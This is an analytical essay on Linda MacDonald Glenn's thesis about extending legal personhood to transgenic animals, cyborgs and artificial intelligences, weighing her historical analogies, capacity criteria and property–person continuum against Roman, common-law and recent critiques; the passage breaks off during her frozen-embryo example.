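# Linda MacDonald Glenn's "Biotechnology at the Margins of Personhood" and legal status for new kinds of beings

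## The paper and the beings it asks about

*Biotechnology at the Margins of Personhood* concerns which beings count in law as persons, with rights of their own, and which are things that somebody may own. The lawyer and bioethicist Linda MacDonald Glenn (2002) wrote it as a master's thesis in biomedical ethics at McGill University in Montreal, submitted in March 2002. The peer-reviewed online *Journal of Evolution and Technology* reprinted it in October 2003 with the same title, table of contents and French abstract (Glenn, 2003).

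Glenn claims that the law will need "an expanded legal notion of personhood" to include some transgenic beings, which carry genes inserted from another species, and some artificial intelligences. If the law keeps its traditional idea of a person, she warns, it may deny basic liberties to beings that can feel. She argues that people are mistaken to fear that widening the idea will harm human dignity, and proposes a scale from property to full personhood on which rights grow by degrees.

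In law, a person need not be a human being. A legal person is any entity that the law treats as able to hold rights or bear duties, such as the owner of a house but not the house itself. A natural person is a human being with that standing. Glenn's examples include resident aliens, whom American courts count as persons under the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees equal protection. A juridical person is a non-human entity that the law treats as a person for some purposes, such as a labour union under the American antitrust statutes. A legal fiction is something a court treats as true to reach a practical or just result. For example, a court may treat a ship as a person so that a claimant can sue it, even though the ship has no will.

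Glenn's concern begins with the term "natural person." Only humans can be natural persons, but she found that neither Congress nor the Supreme Court had ever defined a human being. Nobody needed a definition as long as every candidate was clearly human or clearly not.

### Chimeras, cyborgs and thinking machines

Glenn defines a chimera as a creature "composed of diverse genetic materials", and describes scientists making one by splicing together genes from different species. Biologists use the word more narrowly. Hagen and Gittens (2008) explain in *Patenting Part-Human Chimeras, Transgenics And Stem Cells For Transplantation* that a chimera has two genetically distinct populations of cells, while a transgenic animal has a single population that scientists have altered by adding DNA. The "geep", a mixture of goat and sheep embryos, is therefore a chimera, but the gene-spliced animals Glenn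 describes are not. The difference affects her argument because she asks how many human genes would make a creature human. For a true chimera, one has to ask how many of its cells are human, and presumably also whether they are in the liver or the brain.

Glenn takes her animal examples mostly from company and university announcements. In 1997 Genzyme Transgenics announced mice that produced a human protein, prolactin, in their milk. In 1999 a British company presented two lambs, Cupid and Diana, with a human gene for serum albumin, which doctors use to treat burns. In January 2002 researchers at the University of Missouri announced pigs without a gene that makes the human immune system reject a transplanted organ. As she describes them, these pigs had no added human gene. All these animals are sources of drugs or organs. Nothing in Glenn's account suggests that any of them had a mind unlike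 that of an ordinary mouse, sheep or pig.

In April 2001 the physiologist Sandro Mussa-Ivaldi of Northwestern University announced a small wheeled robot controlled by nerve tissue from a lamprey, an eel-like fish. His team anaesthetised an immature lamprey, removed its brainstem and part of its spinal cord, and kept them in cold, oxygenated salt water. They then used electrodes to connect a few very large nerve cells to the robot. The robot's electronic "eyes" sent signals to the cells, and the cells' responses turned the wheels.

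Johnny Ray, a 63-year-old from Carrollton, Georgia, had a stroke in 1997 that left him conscious but unable to speak or move, a condition called locked-in syndrome. Researchers affiliated with Emory University in Atlanta placed an implant in his brain, where it melded with the tissue. Within a year he could move a computer cursor by thought and had begun to recover some facial movement.

Glenn discusses both cases under the heading of cyborgs. She defines a cyborg as a person who has merged with a mechanical or electronic device and relies on it to survive, and neither case fits very well. She gives no reason to think that Ray would have died without his implant, and he was a natural person before and after the operation. The lamprey robot, as far as anyone can tell, is not a person. She sees the two cases as part of a trend. If nerve tissue can run a machine, and a machine can join a living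 brain, somebody may eventually build something with enough brain tissue to make its status unclear. She asks how much tissue that would take, and whether it would matter if the tissue were human.

Glenn relies on two forecasters of the late 1990s for her discussion of artificial intelligence, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Both extrapolated from Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing power doubles about every eighteen months. Moravec estimated the brain's capacity at about 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second and its storage at about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes. If the trend continued, machines would pass both figures by 2030, and both men expected them to surpass human intelligence by then too. Kurzweil added that a $1,000 computer would equal one human mind by 2030 and all human minds together by 2060. Going from one mind to all of them in thirty years would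 require computing power to double roughly every eleven months, much faster than Moore's law.

As of December 2026, the date they named is still more than three years away. Glenn doubted their reasoning because computing power may not amount to intelligence. She also distrusted the Turing test, which a machine passes by convincing a questioner that it is human, because success might reflect the programmer's skill rather than the computer's. She preferred the writer Thomas Georges's list of eight abilities, including learning from experience and pursuing goals, which a being can have to varying degrees.

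### The Newman and Rifkin patent application

The question of what counts as human had already come before a government office. On 18 December 1997 Stuart Newman, a cell biologist at New York Medical College, applied for a patent on a method of making creatures that are part human and part animal. He had devised it with Jeremy Rifkin, a campaigner against biotechnology. *Rifkin Files Human-Chimp Chimaera Patent* (Weiss, 1998) broke the story in the *Washington Post* on 2 April 1998, which may be why Glenn dates the application to that month. Newman proposed to combine cells from a human embryo with cells from the embryo of a monkey, ape or other animal to form a single embryo, which a woman or an animal would carry. Glenn calls the result a "humanzee", part human and part chimpanzee, but the application also covered many other animals.

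Newman had made no such creature and never intended to. A patent would have let him block anyone else's commercial use of the method for twenty years. A refusal would also serve his purpose, because he could appeal. He and Rifkin wanted the courts to reconsider *Diamond v. Chakrabarty*, the Supreme Court's 5-to-4 decision of 1980 that opened the way to patents on living things.

According to Glenn, the US Patent and Trademark Office refused to patent the creature because it was too close to being human, and the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, forbids owning humans. The office did refuse because the creature was too close to human, but its reliance on the Thirteenth Amendment is harder to confirm.

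The patent office first objected on moral grounds. On 1 April 1998 the commissioner of patents, Bruce Lehman, announced that he would allow no patents on half-human "monsters", as Dowie (2004) recounts in *Gods and Monsters*. Lehman relied on a remark about good morals in an 1817 case about a water pump. No court had used that doctrine since 1977, according to Ho (2000) in *Splicing Morality and Patent Law*, and the office seems to have dropped it. In their first rejection, in June 1999, the examiners wrote that the invention, on its broadest reading, "embraces a human being" and so fell outside patent law (quoted in BioCentury, *PTO turns down Rifkin gambit*, 1999). Ho adds that this rejection raised no constitutional point. The office had invoked the Constitution in a general notice in 1987, without naming an amendment.

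Newman remembers it differently. In PBS's *Extended Interview* he mentions several grounds, including the technical objections that the geep had come first and that his description was too vague. He says the main reason, though, was that some versions of the creature were too human and the Constitution does not let anyone own human beings. His account carries weight because he was the applicant, whereas Ho relied on what Newman and Rifkin had told the press about the first rejection. But he was speaking from memory, and the passages that others quote from the office's letters rely on the patent statute. Glenn may have taken the constitutional ground from Weiss, since her wording on Newman's motives closely follows his article. But Weiss gives that ground as an explanation of the office's general policy, and his article appeared more than a year before any refusal.

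It would have been a weak ground anyway, because a patent on a part-human creature would not by itself have made anybody its owner. As critics of the 1987 notice pointed out, a patent lets its holder stop others from making or selling an invention but gives no right to possess one.

The case was still open when Glenn wrote. The final refusal came on 11 February 2005, after what *U.S. Denies Patent for a Too-Human Hybrid* (Weiss, 2005) called a seven-year effort. The application then in dispute had a different serial number from the 1997 one, and its original claim no longer included chimpanzees, since it covered only mixtures of humans with animals other than primates. *USPTO Examining What It Means to Be "Human"* (IP Updates, 2005) quotes the examiners' reasons, which were that a mixed embryo might still grow into an animal whose cells were all, or nearly all, of one kind, and that the claim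 to the creature's descendants might cover a human being with no animal cells.

The office did not say how human an organism could be and still be patented. Its deputy commissioner, John Doll, admitted that he did not think anyone knew "in terms of crude percentages", and asked Congress or the courts for guidance. Congress has since barred patents on human organisms, as the USPTO notes in *2105 Patent Eligible Subject Matter* (2019).

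### Why neither genes nor species will do

Glenn thinks biology can't supply the missing definition, and she considers genes first. People's genomes vary, so a law that strictly defined a human by the standard genome, with its 46 chromosomes, would exclude anyone with a small genetic difference. She adds that if a doctor inserted an animal sequence into someone's chromosomes as an enhancement, nobody could verify it, though cheap sequencing has since weakened this point.

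Glenn's other argument is that a genetic definition is of little use because 97 per cent of the human genome consists of genes shared with other species, "chimps, fruit flies, even common brewer's yeast". No single figure can be right for all three, since the chimpanzee is a far closer relative than yeast. Her conclusion does not follow from the overlap either. She compares genomes to a dictionary and the Bible, which use the same alphabet to very different effect, but the two books are easy to tell apart. Her first argument is much better. Wherever the lawmaker draws the line, some people may fall on the wrong side of it for reasons that have nothing to do with why persons matter.

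Species membership looks more promising, because it tolerates variation between individuals. Glenn's answer is that biologists disagree about what a species is, and she lists eight concepts:

- The biological concept, the usual textbook one, groups populations whose members can breed with one another.
- The morphological concept groups organisms that look alike.
- The typological concept treats individuals as imperfect copies of an ideal type.
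- The evolutionary and phylogenetic concepts both go by lines of descent.
- The recognition concept goes by a shared system of fertilisation.
- The ecological concept goes by the place a lineage occupies in its environment.
- The nominalist concept makes a species no more than a convenient name.

Even if everyone accepted the biological species concept, it would not draw clear lines between species over time. Glenn says the common ancestor of humans and orangutans lived in East Africa about 15 million years ago. Anyone who could trace the descent from that ancestor to a living person would find that each generation had compatible mates and bore offspring. No generation would be the first of a new species, yet the ancestor and the living person belong to different species. Anthropologists have the same trouble separating *Homo erectus* from *Homo sapiens*, and have given names such as *Homo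 heidelbergensis* to the forms in between.

A defender of the species test can grant all this. Blurred species boundaries in the distant past do not make it hard to classify anyone now alive, and courts apply vague terms every day. The vagueness becomes a practical problem only if somebody makes an intermediate creature, so Glenn imagines an orangutan that scientists have altered, through its genes or a brain chip, until it has almost every human quality except the ability to breed with humans. Under the biological species concept, it is still an orangutan. Should the law leave it open to torture, enslavement, murder and imprisonment because it cannot mate with a human?

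It is hard to say yes, and anyone who says no accepts that a being need not be human to deserve basic protection. Species membership could still play a large role, since a legislature could count every human being as a person and admit the orangutan as well. But the orangutan's claim rests on its mind, so the example replaces a biological test with a mental one, and mental tests may exclude some humans. Hagen and Gittens proposed a similar shift in patent law. They found the biological concept of a human too vague to determine what can be patented, and proposed barring patents on reflective, rational agents, whether or not they are human.

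### Annas's treaty

The lawyer George Annas would rather prevent such creatures from being created. In the *Emory Law Journal* in 2000, he proposed a "human species protection treaty" enforced by an international criminal tribunal. According to Glenn, the treaty would ban replication cloning, human genetic engineering, human–machine cyborgs, transplants from animals, artificial organs, embryo research and alterations of the brain. Annas feared for the survival of the species and worried that someone would create a race of slaves. He also asked whether people could change their human nature without undermining the rights that depend on it.

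Glenn shares the fear of a slave race and admires the idea of a tribunal, but she objects that the draft protects the human species without defining it. She also objects to its assumption that the risk lies only in tampering with humans, since a sentient being might come from human genes in another animal or from artificial intelligence. She thinks it is too late to ban every transfer of human genes into animals, and Cupid and Diana had indeed already been born. She argues that human nature is changing anyway, and rewrites Annas's question to ask whether people can preserve human rights and dignity despite that change.

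Glenn sees more promise in removing the profit motive. In 2000, the Council for Responsible Genetics, which Newman had helped found, adopted a "Genetic Bill of Rights" that would end all patents on living organisms. Glenn reasons that without patents, nobody would have a financial incentive to make a race of servants. But she doubts that governments attached to economic rights will ever agree to end these patents.

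"Too late" is a fair answer about lambs that make a blood protein, but not about creatures whose status would really be in doubt. Nobody had made any of those in 2002, so a ban could still have come in time. Newman, who had worked out how one might be made, sided with Annas. He answered "Don't do it" when PBS asked what he would tell a scientist who was putting human brain cells into monkeys.

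## The argument from slaves, women, children and corporations

Annas wanted to stop new kinds of beings from coming into existence, but Glenn expects them to arrive and looks to legal history for a way to accommodate them. She describes a legal journey "from property to persons" in which slaves, women and children slowly gained rights. She also points to corporations, which became legal persons without being human. She concludes that the law can grant personhood to new kinds of beings and should grant it to some of them.

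### Roman slaves, wives and children

Glenn writes that in Roman law a person was any being with rights, and a thing was whatever a person could have rights over. Slaves, women, children and the insane supposedly lacked free will, so they counted as property. Her source for this is Steven Wise, a lawyer who was arguing for the legal rights of animals.

Gaius, a Roman jurist of the second century, divides the law into persons, things and actions, and persons into "freemen and slaves" (*Gai Institutiones*, translated by Poste, 1904). He therefore counts slaves as persons, but as Schermaier (2023) points out in *The Position of Roman Slaves*, he also lists a slave among the things one can touch, along with land, clothes and gold. Schermaier concludes that the modern opposition between persons and things does not fit Rome, where a slave was "a person without status". Masters owned slaves, but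 a slave's dealings could bind his master, and if a master's will asked for a slave to be freed, the slave could enforce the request against the heir. None of this implies that jurists respected slaves. Fortunat Stagl (2018), in *The gayana conception of "person" and the partial legal capacity of slaves*, takes "person" here as a technical term that helped jurists to be precise about the rights they denied to slaves.

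Wives and children were even further from being things. A wife came into her husband's "hand" only through certain forms of marriage, and then had the legal standing of his daughter. The best evidence for Glenn's reading is that a father could convey his child to someone else by the same ceremony, with scales and a piece of bronze, that he would use to sell a slave or an ox. By Gaius's time, however, fathers did this almost only to release the child from their power. A wife could make her husband release her by divorcing him. A woman was independent if she had no living father or grandfather and was not in a husband's hand. She owned property and could make a will, though she needed a guardian.

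The strict division between persons and things came much later. Bersani (2024), in *Persona, Homo, Res*, traces it to jurists of the sixteenth to eighteenth centuries. In 1642 Arnold Vinnen still wrote that one could consider a slave either as a thing or as a person. By the 1720s Heinecke was calling it a most certain axiom that anyone without status was a thing and not a person under Roman law. Bersani attributes the change to the serfdom and slavery of the jurists' own time.

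This mistake damages Glenn's argument, because if Roman slaves, wives and children were already persons of low status, they are not examples of things that became persons. But the correct history helps her in one respect. A legal system that lasted for centuries recognized some beings as both persons and property, and she wants the law to do so again.

### Wives and children at common law

Glenn says that a married woman in England or the United States was legally only slightly better off than a slave, and that she was her husband's property. Coverture, the doctrine that merged a wife's legal identity into her husband's, made him the outright owner of her movable goods, but he did not own her. According to *Women under the Traditional System of Coverture*, unmarried women could sue, make wills and act as guardians, and wives kept legal rights but lost their autonomy. Even this account may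 be too simple. Edwards (2026) argues in *The Misleading Historical Claims of Coverture* that the principles were less rigid than they appear in William Blackstone's *Commentaries*, an eighteenth-century account that many later writers took as a description of wives' actual status.

Glenn's other evidence comes largely from an article by Dianne Post in favour of abolishing marriage. It includes a recorded transfer of a wife in 1767, which shows what some people did but not that the law let a husband own his wife. It also includes the false claim that "rule of thumb" comes from a law allowing a man to beat his wife with a rod no thicker than his thumb. The phrase already meant a rough measure in the seventeenth century, and historians have found no such English law. An English judge, Francis Buller, was rumoured to have approved a stick of that size in 1782, and in 1868 a North Carolina trial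 judge did use the thumb as his standard when he ruled for a husband who had whipped his wife. The state's supreme court rejected the standard but upheld the result, because it did not want to interfere in households over minor injuries. Husbands could therefore beat their wives with little to fear from the courts, which is enough for Glenn's argument. She also cites rulings of the Canadian Supreme Court from 1860 and 1873, before that court existed, but this does not matter much either.

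In discussing children, Glenn relies on the law professor Barbara Bennett Woodhouse. Well into the nineteenth century, a father could enlist his sons in the army and keep the bounty, promise his young daughters in marriage, and collect his children's wages. He could leave his children in his will to someone other than their mother. As late as 1920, a parent in nine American states who killed a child while punishing the child could plead a legal excuse for homicide. These were harsh powers, but they were powers over persons, because killing a child, unlike killing an ox, was a homicide that needed an excuse.

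### Four cases

*Somerset v. Stewart* (1772) is Glenn's best example of a court changing someone's legal status. Waldau (2001) gives the facts in *Will the Heavens Fall?* Kidnappers took James Somerset from Africa in 1749 and brought him to Virginia, where Charles Stewart bought him. Stewart took him to England in 1769, and two years later Somerset ran away. Stewart's agents caught him and chained him in the hold of a ship bound for Jamaica, where Stewart meant to sell him. The abolitionist Granville Sharp arranged a petition for habeas corpus, a writ that requires a jailer to justify holding someone. Lord Mansfield, the chief justice, ordered Somerset's release. In the version of the judgment that Glenn quotes, Mansfield called slavery "so odious" that only positive law, such as a statute, could support it, and he found no such law in England.

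The US Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Dred Scott* (1857). Scott claimed his freedom because his master had taken him to live in Illinois and in a northern territory, where slavery was illegal, but the justices ruled against him by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Taney wrote that Black people, enslaved or free, had not been part of the people who founded the country and could not be citizens. Glenn says this put them on the same legal level as domestic animals. The comparison is close to the spirit of Taney's opinion, but American law, like Roman law, treated slaves as both persons and property. The Constitution called them "persons" when it counted three-fifths of them towards each state's seats in Congress.

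In *Minor v. Happersett* (1875), Virginia Minor argued that Missouri could not restrict voting to men, because the Fourteenth Amendment protects the privileges of citizens. The Supreme Court agreed that women were persons and citizens, but held that citizenship did not include the right to vote. The case shows that the law can recognize someone as a person and still grant them few rights.

The Canadian "Persons" case of 1929 was also narrower than its name suggests. The question was whether women were "qualified persons" who could sit in the Senate, though Glenn writes that Canadian courts did not recognise women as persons before then. Most Canadian women could already vote in federal elections, and one sat in the House of Commons. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled in 1928 that women were not "qualified persons", and the Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court of appeal, reversed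 that decision. Lord Sankey compared the constitution to a "living tree capable of growth and expansion within its natural limits". Glenn emphasises the growth but does not ask whether a machine or an altered ape would fall within the limits.

### Corporations, and the step from "can" to "should"

Glenn says that the US Supreme Court first declared corporations to be persons under the Fourteenth Amendment in *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886), abruptly and with little explanation. The Court's opinion did not decide that question. The railroad won the tax case because a state board had wrongly included its fences in an assessment. Before the lawyers began, Chief Justice Morrison Waite told them that the justices did not want to hear argument on whether the equal protection clause applied to these corporations, since they all thought it did. The court reporter, Bancroft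 Davis, put this remark in his headnote, a summary with no legal force. He had checked with Waite, who left the choice to him and observed that the Court had avoided the constitutional question.

The error does not weaken Glenn's argument, because she also cites *Pembina Consolidated Silver Mining v. Pennsylvania*. In that case, decided two years later, the Court said in the opinion itself that "person" includes a private corporation.

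Corporations alone prove that the law can extend personhood. If lawmakers can make a legal person of something with no mind or body, no legal principle prevents them from doing the same for a robot or a transgenic animal. But the example of corporations gives lawmakers no reason to do so. Corporations became persons because people found it useful to trade with them and sue them, and nobody thought a corporation would suffer otherwise.

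Glenn's argument that the law should extend personhood depends on the examples of slaves and women. Emancipation was right because slaves had the same capacity to suffer and to run their own lives as their owners did, and the law had wrongly ignored it. To apply this argument to a new being, she needs the further premise that the being has whatever made the old exclusions wrong. Her history cannot establish this, since everyone in it who gained rights for their own sake was human. *Somerset* does not establish it either. Mansfield presumed that a man is free unless some law makes him a slave, but under the common law a domestic animal is property unless some law says otherwise.

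Glenn tries to fill this gap with an argument from moral progress. If beings had value only because people valued them, she reasons, the slave trade and the experiments of Nazi doctors would have been acceptable by the standards of their time. She concludes that some beings have inherent value, which the law must respect. This is a good argument that a whole society can be wrong about who matters, but it does not identify the beings that today's society is wrong about. Her wording even covers valuable "things" and "ideas", although an idea cannot benefit from liberty.

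### Whether courts will lead

Glenn stresses that courts can extend rights by reinterpreting the word "person", and she values their flexibility in hard cases. She also wants legislation, though she expects legislatures to avoid controversy. Her American examples are awkward for her because, as she says, it took constitutional amendments to reverse *Dred Scott* and *Minor*. The Thirteenth and Fourteenth Amendments followed a civil war, and women waited 45 years after *Minor* for the Nineteenth. An amendment normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and the approval of three-quarters of the states. The people it would help may have no vote on it, as most American women did not before 1920.

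*Somerset* and the Persons case support the opposite view, because in both judges acted without waiting for a new statute. But Mansfield's ruling left slavery in the colonies alone, and Parliament ended it in most of them by an Act of 1833. The legislature of Upper Canada had passed its own Act in 1793, although, contrary to what Glenn implies, that Act freed nobody who was already a slave. The women in the Persons case won only on appeal to London, after Canada's highest court had ruled against them. On this record, courts sometimes act before legislatures when the claimant is plainly human and no statute stands in the way, but there is little reason to expect them to do so for a being whose humanity is in dispute.

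### Recent opponents and defenders

Someone can accept most of Glenn's history and still reject her conclusion. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, the legal scholar Chesterman (2026) agrees that the history of law is partly a history of expanding personhood. But he thinks that although most legal systems could recognise an AI as a person, none has to and none should at present. He separates instrumental reasons for personhood, such as convenience in business, from inherent ones, which rest on moral worth.

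His instrumental argument is that the comparison with corporations fails because a corporation's decisions can be traced to the human beings who make it up. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which owns nothing. Business doesn't require software to be a legal person either, since American law already recognises contracts that software concludes on someone's behalf. Requiring the car to carry insurance or hold assets would answer part of this objection, but lawmakers could impose the same duty on the manufacturer instead.

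On the inherent case for personhood, Chesterman calls the analogy with emancipation "powerful but perilous". Slaves could suffer, whereas he thinks machines only simulate a response, and equating the two risks trivialising what the abolitionists achieved. He would reconsider if a machine showed sustained consciousness, empathy and accountability. His argument therefore depends on Glenn's missing premise, which he thinks is false of AI so far. He also says that the class of legal persons rarely shrinks. The jurists Bersani discusses are a counterexample, at least in legal theory, because they removed slaves from a category in which Gaius had placed them.

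Lisa Siraganian, a professor of comparative thought and literature at Johns Hopkins University, is more hostile to this kind of argument. Her book *The Problem of Personhood* (2026), from which she adapted *Tool or Colleague?* (2026), opposes giving rights to trees, corporations and robots. She observes that advocates tell the same story of progressive expansion for corporations, fetuses, animals and trees. *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026), Jacobin's review of the book, gives two examples from early 2026: a New Zealand politician proposed legal personhood for whales, and the governor of Puerto Rico granted it to zygotes. Few people would call both progress, so anyone who favours one needs a reason other than the historical expansion of rights.

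Siraganian also objects to how advocates argue for AI in particular. Treating a chess program as if it wanted to win often helps people predict its moves, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett called this taking the "intentional stance". She thinks some legal theorists slide from this useful pretence to claiming that the program really has intentions, and then that the law must respect them. People made the program for their own purposes, and everyday words such as "learns" and "draws" make it sound like a person. This is a serious objection to inferring a mind from behaviour, though it does not prove that no machine could have one. Her appeal to the daily failures of Siri and ChatGPT adds little, since a system that made no mistakes could still have no mind.

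Among the theorists she criticises, Samir Chopra and Laurence White go furthest in defending personhood for AI. They wrote in 2011 that refusing personhood to autonomous artificial agents would at best be a "chauvinistic" way of preserving a special status for biological creatures. But a refusal is chauvinistic only if the agents have what matters for personhood, so this argument too assumes the missing premise that they do. In the early 1990s, Lawrence Solum was drawn to a comparison with slave owners who denied slaves rights because they were not white, but he finally rejected it.

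Waldau has a better reply, although he published it 25 years before Siraganian's book and was defending animals. He compares only the state of opinion about slavery and about animal rights, without claiming that animals resemble slaves. In 1772 Britain was the world's leading slave trader, and most educated people thought Africans inferior, yet a minority drew the opposite conclusion from the same religious and legal heritage. Waldau infers that widespread ridicule is poor evidence against a claim, and that proposals for animal rights should be considered on their merits.

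This modest use of the analogy survives Siraganian's criticism because it does not rely on any trend. It also supports the case for some of Glenn's beings more than others. An altered chimpanzee that screams when someone hurts it did not learn to do so from human writing, so its scream is reasonably good evidence of pain. A chatbot's complaint of pain is much weaker evidence, because the chatbot learned its words from people who had felt pain.

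## Her criteria for personhood and the scale from property to person

An animal's scream may be good evidence of pain, but a court would still have to decide whether the ability to feel pain makes a being a person. Philosophers have more often proposed reason, self-awareness or communication as the test. A capacity criterion is a test that grants personhood for a mental ability of this kind. Glenn has no formal method for judging such criteria, but she repeatedly asks whether a criterion would exclude human beings whom society already protects, and whether anyone could verify that a being meets it.

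### Reason and suffering

Immanuel Kant held that human beings have dignity because they are rational agents who set their own goals. Glenn objects that a newborn baby, a person in a coma and someone with a severe mental disability cannot do this, yet society protects all of them. She also infers from Kant's silence about such people that he thought them unworthy of respect. That inference is weak, but her objection does not depend on it. She adds that Kant's criterion is "perfectly suited for artificial intelligence". The expert systems of her day could already take in facts, request more, reach a decision and explain it, so a test based on reason might count a program as a person while excluding a baby.

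The philosopher H. Tristram Engelhardt accepted that fetuses, infants and people with profound mental disabilities are human but not persons. He thought people owed animals kindness but not respect, and he opposed animal protection laws because they interfere with owners' property. Glenn replies that history gives little reason to rely on kindness alone.

Joseph Fletcher, an Episcopalian theologian and bioethicist, proposed a much longer test with fifteen traits: minimum intelligence, self-awareness, self-control, a sense of time, a sense of the future, a sense of the past, the ability to relate to others, concern for others, communication, control of one's existence, curiosity, capacity for change, a balance of reason and feeling, idiosyncrasy, and a working neocortex, the outer layer of the brain. Most people lack some of these at one time or another.

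Fletcher said that a severely disabled child with Down's syndrome was not a person. He also hoped that scientists would make "parahumans", chimeras and cyborgs to do dangerous and demeaning work. Glenn calls this a plan for a slave race, and notes that he never asked whether such creatures would suffer. She still thinks his list of traits for personhood could be useful if personhood came in degrees, because a being that lacked a few of them would lose only some of its standing.

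Daniel Dennett reduced earlier proposals to six conditions for personhood. A person is rational, has conscious states, can communicate and is self-aware. Others take a certain attitude towards a person, who can return it. Dennett recognised that no human being meets all six conditions all the time, since people sleep and act irrationally. Glenn adds that nobody can verify self-awareness, and challenges her readers to prove that she has it.

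Dennett used "second-order volition" as his evidence of self-awareness. It means having wishes about one's own wishes, as when a smoker wants to stop wanting cigarettes. Glenn thinks dogs have it too, and cites Dennett's story about a dog whose master was sitting in the only chair the dog could use. The dog scratched at the door as if it wanted to go out, and when the master got up to open it, the dog ran back and took the chair. But this is evidence of a different ability, because the trick required a wish about what the master would believe, not about the dog's own wishes.

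Glenn's demand for verification is also too strict. Nobody can directly observe another being's pain either, and courts decide every day what a defendant intended without being able to observe it. She partly concedes this when she says that people treat anyone who acts conscious as conscious.

The English utilitarian Jeremy Bentham offered a rival to all these tests, which was to ask whether a being can suffer rather than whether it can reason or talk. He pointed out that a grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old infant. His test protects infants and most of the other people Kant's test excludes, but not the permanently unconscious. It does not by itself give anyone rights. Glenn explains that utilitarians count equal suffering equally but may still allow harm to an animal or a human if the benefit is large enough. She also asks whether an artificial intelligence could suffer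 mentally without a body, and leaves the question open.

### Three legal definitions

Glenn reviews three attempts to turn such criteria into law. In a 1992 law review comment, Michael Rivard argued that courts should extend constitutional personhood to some transgenic species. A species would qualify if its average mature member was self-aware and had mental capacities at least equal to a human's. Glenn likes his case for a broad reading of "person" but rejects his use of Dennett's criterion of self-awareness, which she thinks nobody can verify and dogs already meet. She gives him no credit for judging a species by its average mature member. That rule would protect a transgenic infant that was not yet self-aware, so it avoids the problem that infants pose for Kant's criterion.

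Charles Kester's Uniform Definition of Persons Act, a model statute, bases personhood on consciousness. An individual is a person if its body sustains the functions necessary for consciousness, and a dead person if its body once sustained them but never can again. Accepted medical theories determine what these functions are. If an individual belongs to a species whose members have the bodily functions for self-consciousness, the court presumes that it is a person until someone shows otherwise. A living organism must have a complete genetic code to qualify as an individual, but every non-biological object qualifies, so a conscious machine could be a person.

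Glenn complains that Kester does not define consciousness or clearly distinguish it from self-consciousness. She is puzzled that he allows for machines as persons but dismisses animals, which can certainly suffer. The main clause of his statute would nevertheless cover a dog, since it requires only a body that sustains consciousness, and a dog's body does. The statute has a practical gap for machines, because medicine has no accepted standard for consciousness in a computer.

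Glenn prefers the definition that Rachel Fishman published in 1989. Fishman feared that someone with altered genes might lose legal rights by no longer counting as a member of the human species. Her statute would define "human being" in two ways:

- The term would include any genetically altered animal with at least one higher faculty. Her examples are reasoning, evaluating principles, speech and communication, relationships with humans on an equal footing, awareness of oneself, and concern for others.
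- It would also include any creature born of the egg and sperm of human parents, whether or not conception took place in the womb and whether or not anyone altered the embryo.

Glenn says that only this definition satisfies our moral intuitions. It does better than Fletcher's list because one faculty is enough, and because infants and people with severe disabilities qualify by birth, whatever their abilities. But it draws some odd lines. An altered chimpanzee that could reason would be a human being, while an unaltered one that reasoned equally well would not. Read literally, the definition also leaves out human clones, since they are not conceived with a father's sperm. It also excludes machines, since a computer is neither an altered animal nor the offspring of human parents. Glenn does not mention this exclusion, although she wanted the law to accommodate some artificial intelligences.

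### How the continuum works

Her own proposal, the property–person continuum, has four regions:

- **Property** consists of inanimate objects, land and other things that cannot suffer.
- **Quasi-property** is something that people may control but not treat as an ordinary possession. The Rhode Island Supreme Court applied the idea to a dead body in 1872, and later courts have treated frozen embryos in a similar way.
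- **Quasi-personhood** brings basic rights, most of them negative rights, which are freedoms from interference. Glenn's examples are freedom from torture, freedom from close confinement or imprisonment, and bodily integrity.
- **Full personhood** belongs to Kant's rational, autonomous individual. It adds positive rights, such as the right to vote, and the responsibilities that accompany them.

A court would use a balancing test to place a being on the scale from property to person, granting it more rights the more "apparently rational, autonomous, or communicative" it is. Because the being only has to appear to have these traits, the court would not have to prove what goes on in its mind, but a being that convincingly imitated reason could also gain rights.

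Glenn thinks American law already works much like her scale. Children cannot vote, but their being unable to communicate does not permit anyone to experiment on them. A corporation may own property but cannot refuse to incriminate itself. Children fit her scale well, but a corporation, which belongs at the bottom with property because it cannot suffer, holds positive rights that she reserves for the top.

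### The chimpanzees, the embryos and the soldiers

Glenn applies the scale to three imaginary cases. In one, scientists have genetically engineered baby chimpanzees with human vocal cords, and early reports suggest that some can use language about as well as a child under five. Some of the scientists welcome them as a breakthrough for medical research. The owners say that the chimpanzees are property, that they are treated humanely, and that the public has no say in how they live. Other scientists and animal rights groups reply that confining and experimenting on them amounts to creating a slave race. Someone asks a court to declare the chimpanzees' legal status, and no statute gives a clear answer.

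Under the present division, the court must either leave the chimpanzees as property or make them persons. With the continuum, it could recognise only a right to bodily integrity, which would protect them from enslavement and vivisection without giving them a vote. Glenn regards this ability to fit the remedy to the being as the main advantage of her approach.

She suggests what the court might consider but does not say how it should rule. She points out that the chimpanzees are over 99 per cent genetically identical to humans, but this carries little weight given her own argument that shared genes cannot define a human. Her better suggestion is to ask whether the new vocal cords give the chimpanzees an ability to communicate or only make people notice one they already had. If they already had it, ordinary chimpanzees have an equally good claim. And if the reason to forbid vivisection is that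 it hurts, the new vocal cords make no difference, because a chimpanzee without them suffers just as much.

Under Fishman's definition, however, these chimpanzees would be human beings, with no intermediate status, because they are genetically altered animals that can speak. Glenn recommends both the definition and the continuum, but a court could not follow both in this case.

In the embryo case, a couple freeze several embryos and agree that if they divorce, another couple or researchers may have them. After the divorce, the man remarries and has a clinic implant the embryos in an artificial womb without telling his former wife. Six weeks later, when two of them have begun to form a brain and spine, she asks a court to have them destroyed. Glenn says the continuum would let the court go beyond treating an embryo as part of a woman's body, but she does not say where on it the embryos belong.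 They have no reason, autonomy or communication, and at six weeks they probably cannot suffer either. Anyone who wants to place them above quasi-property has to appeal to what they may become, which her scale does not measure.

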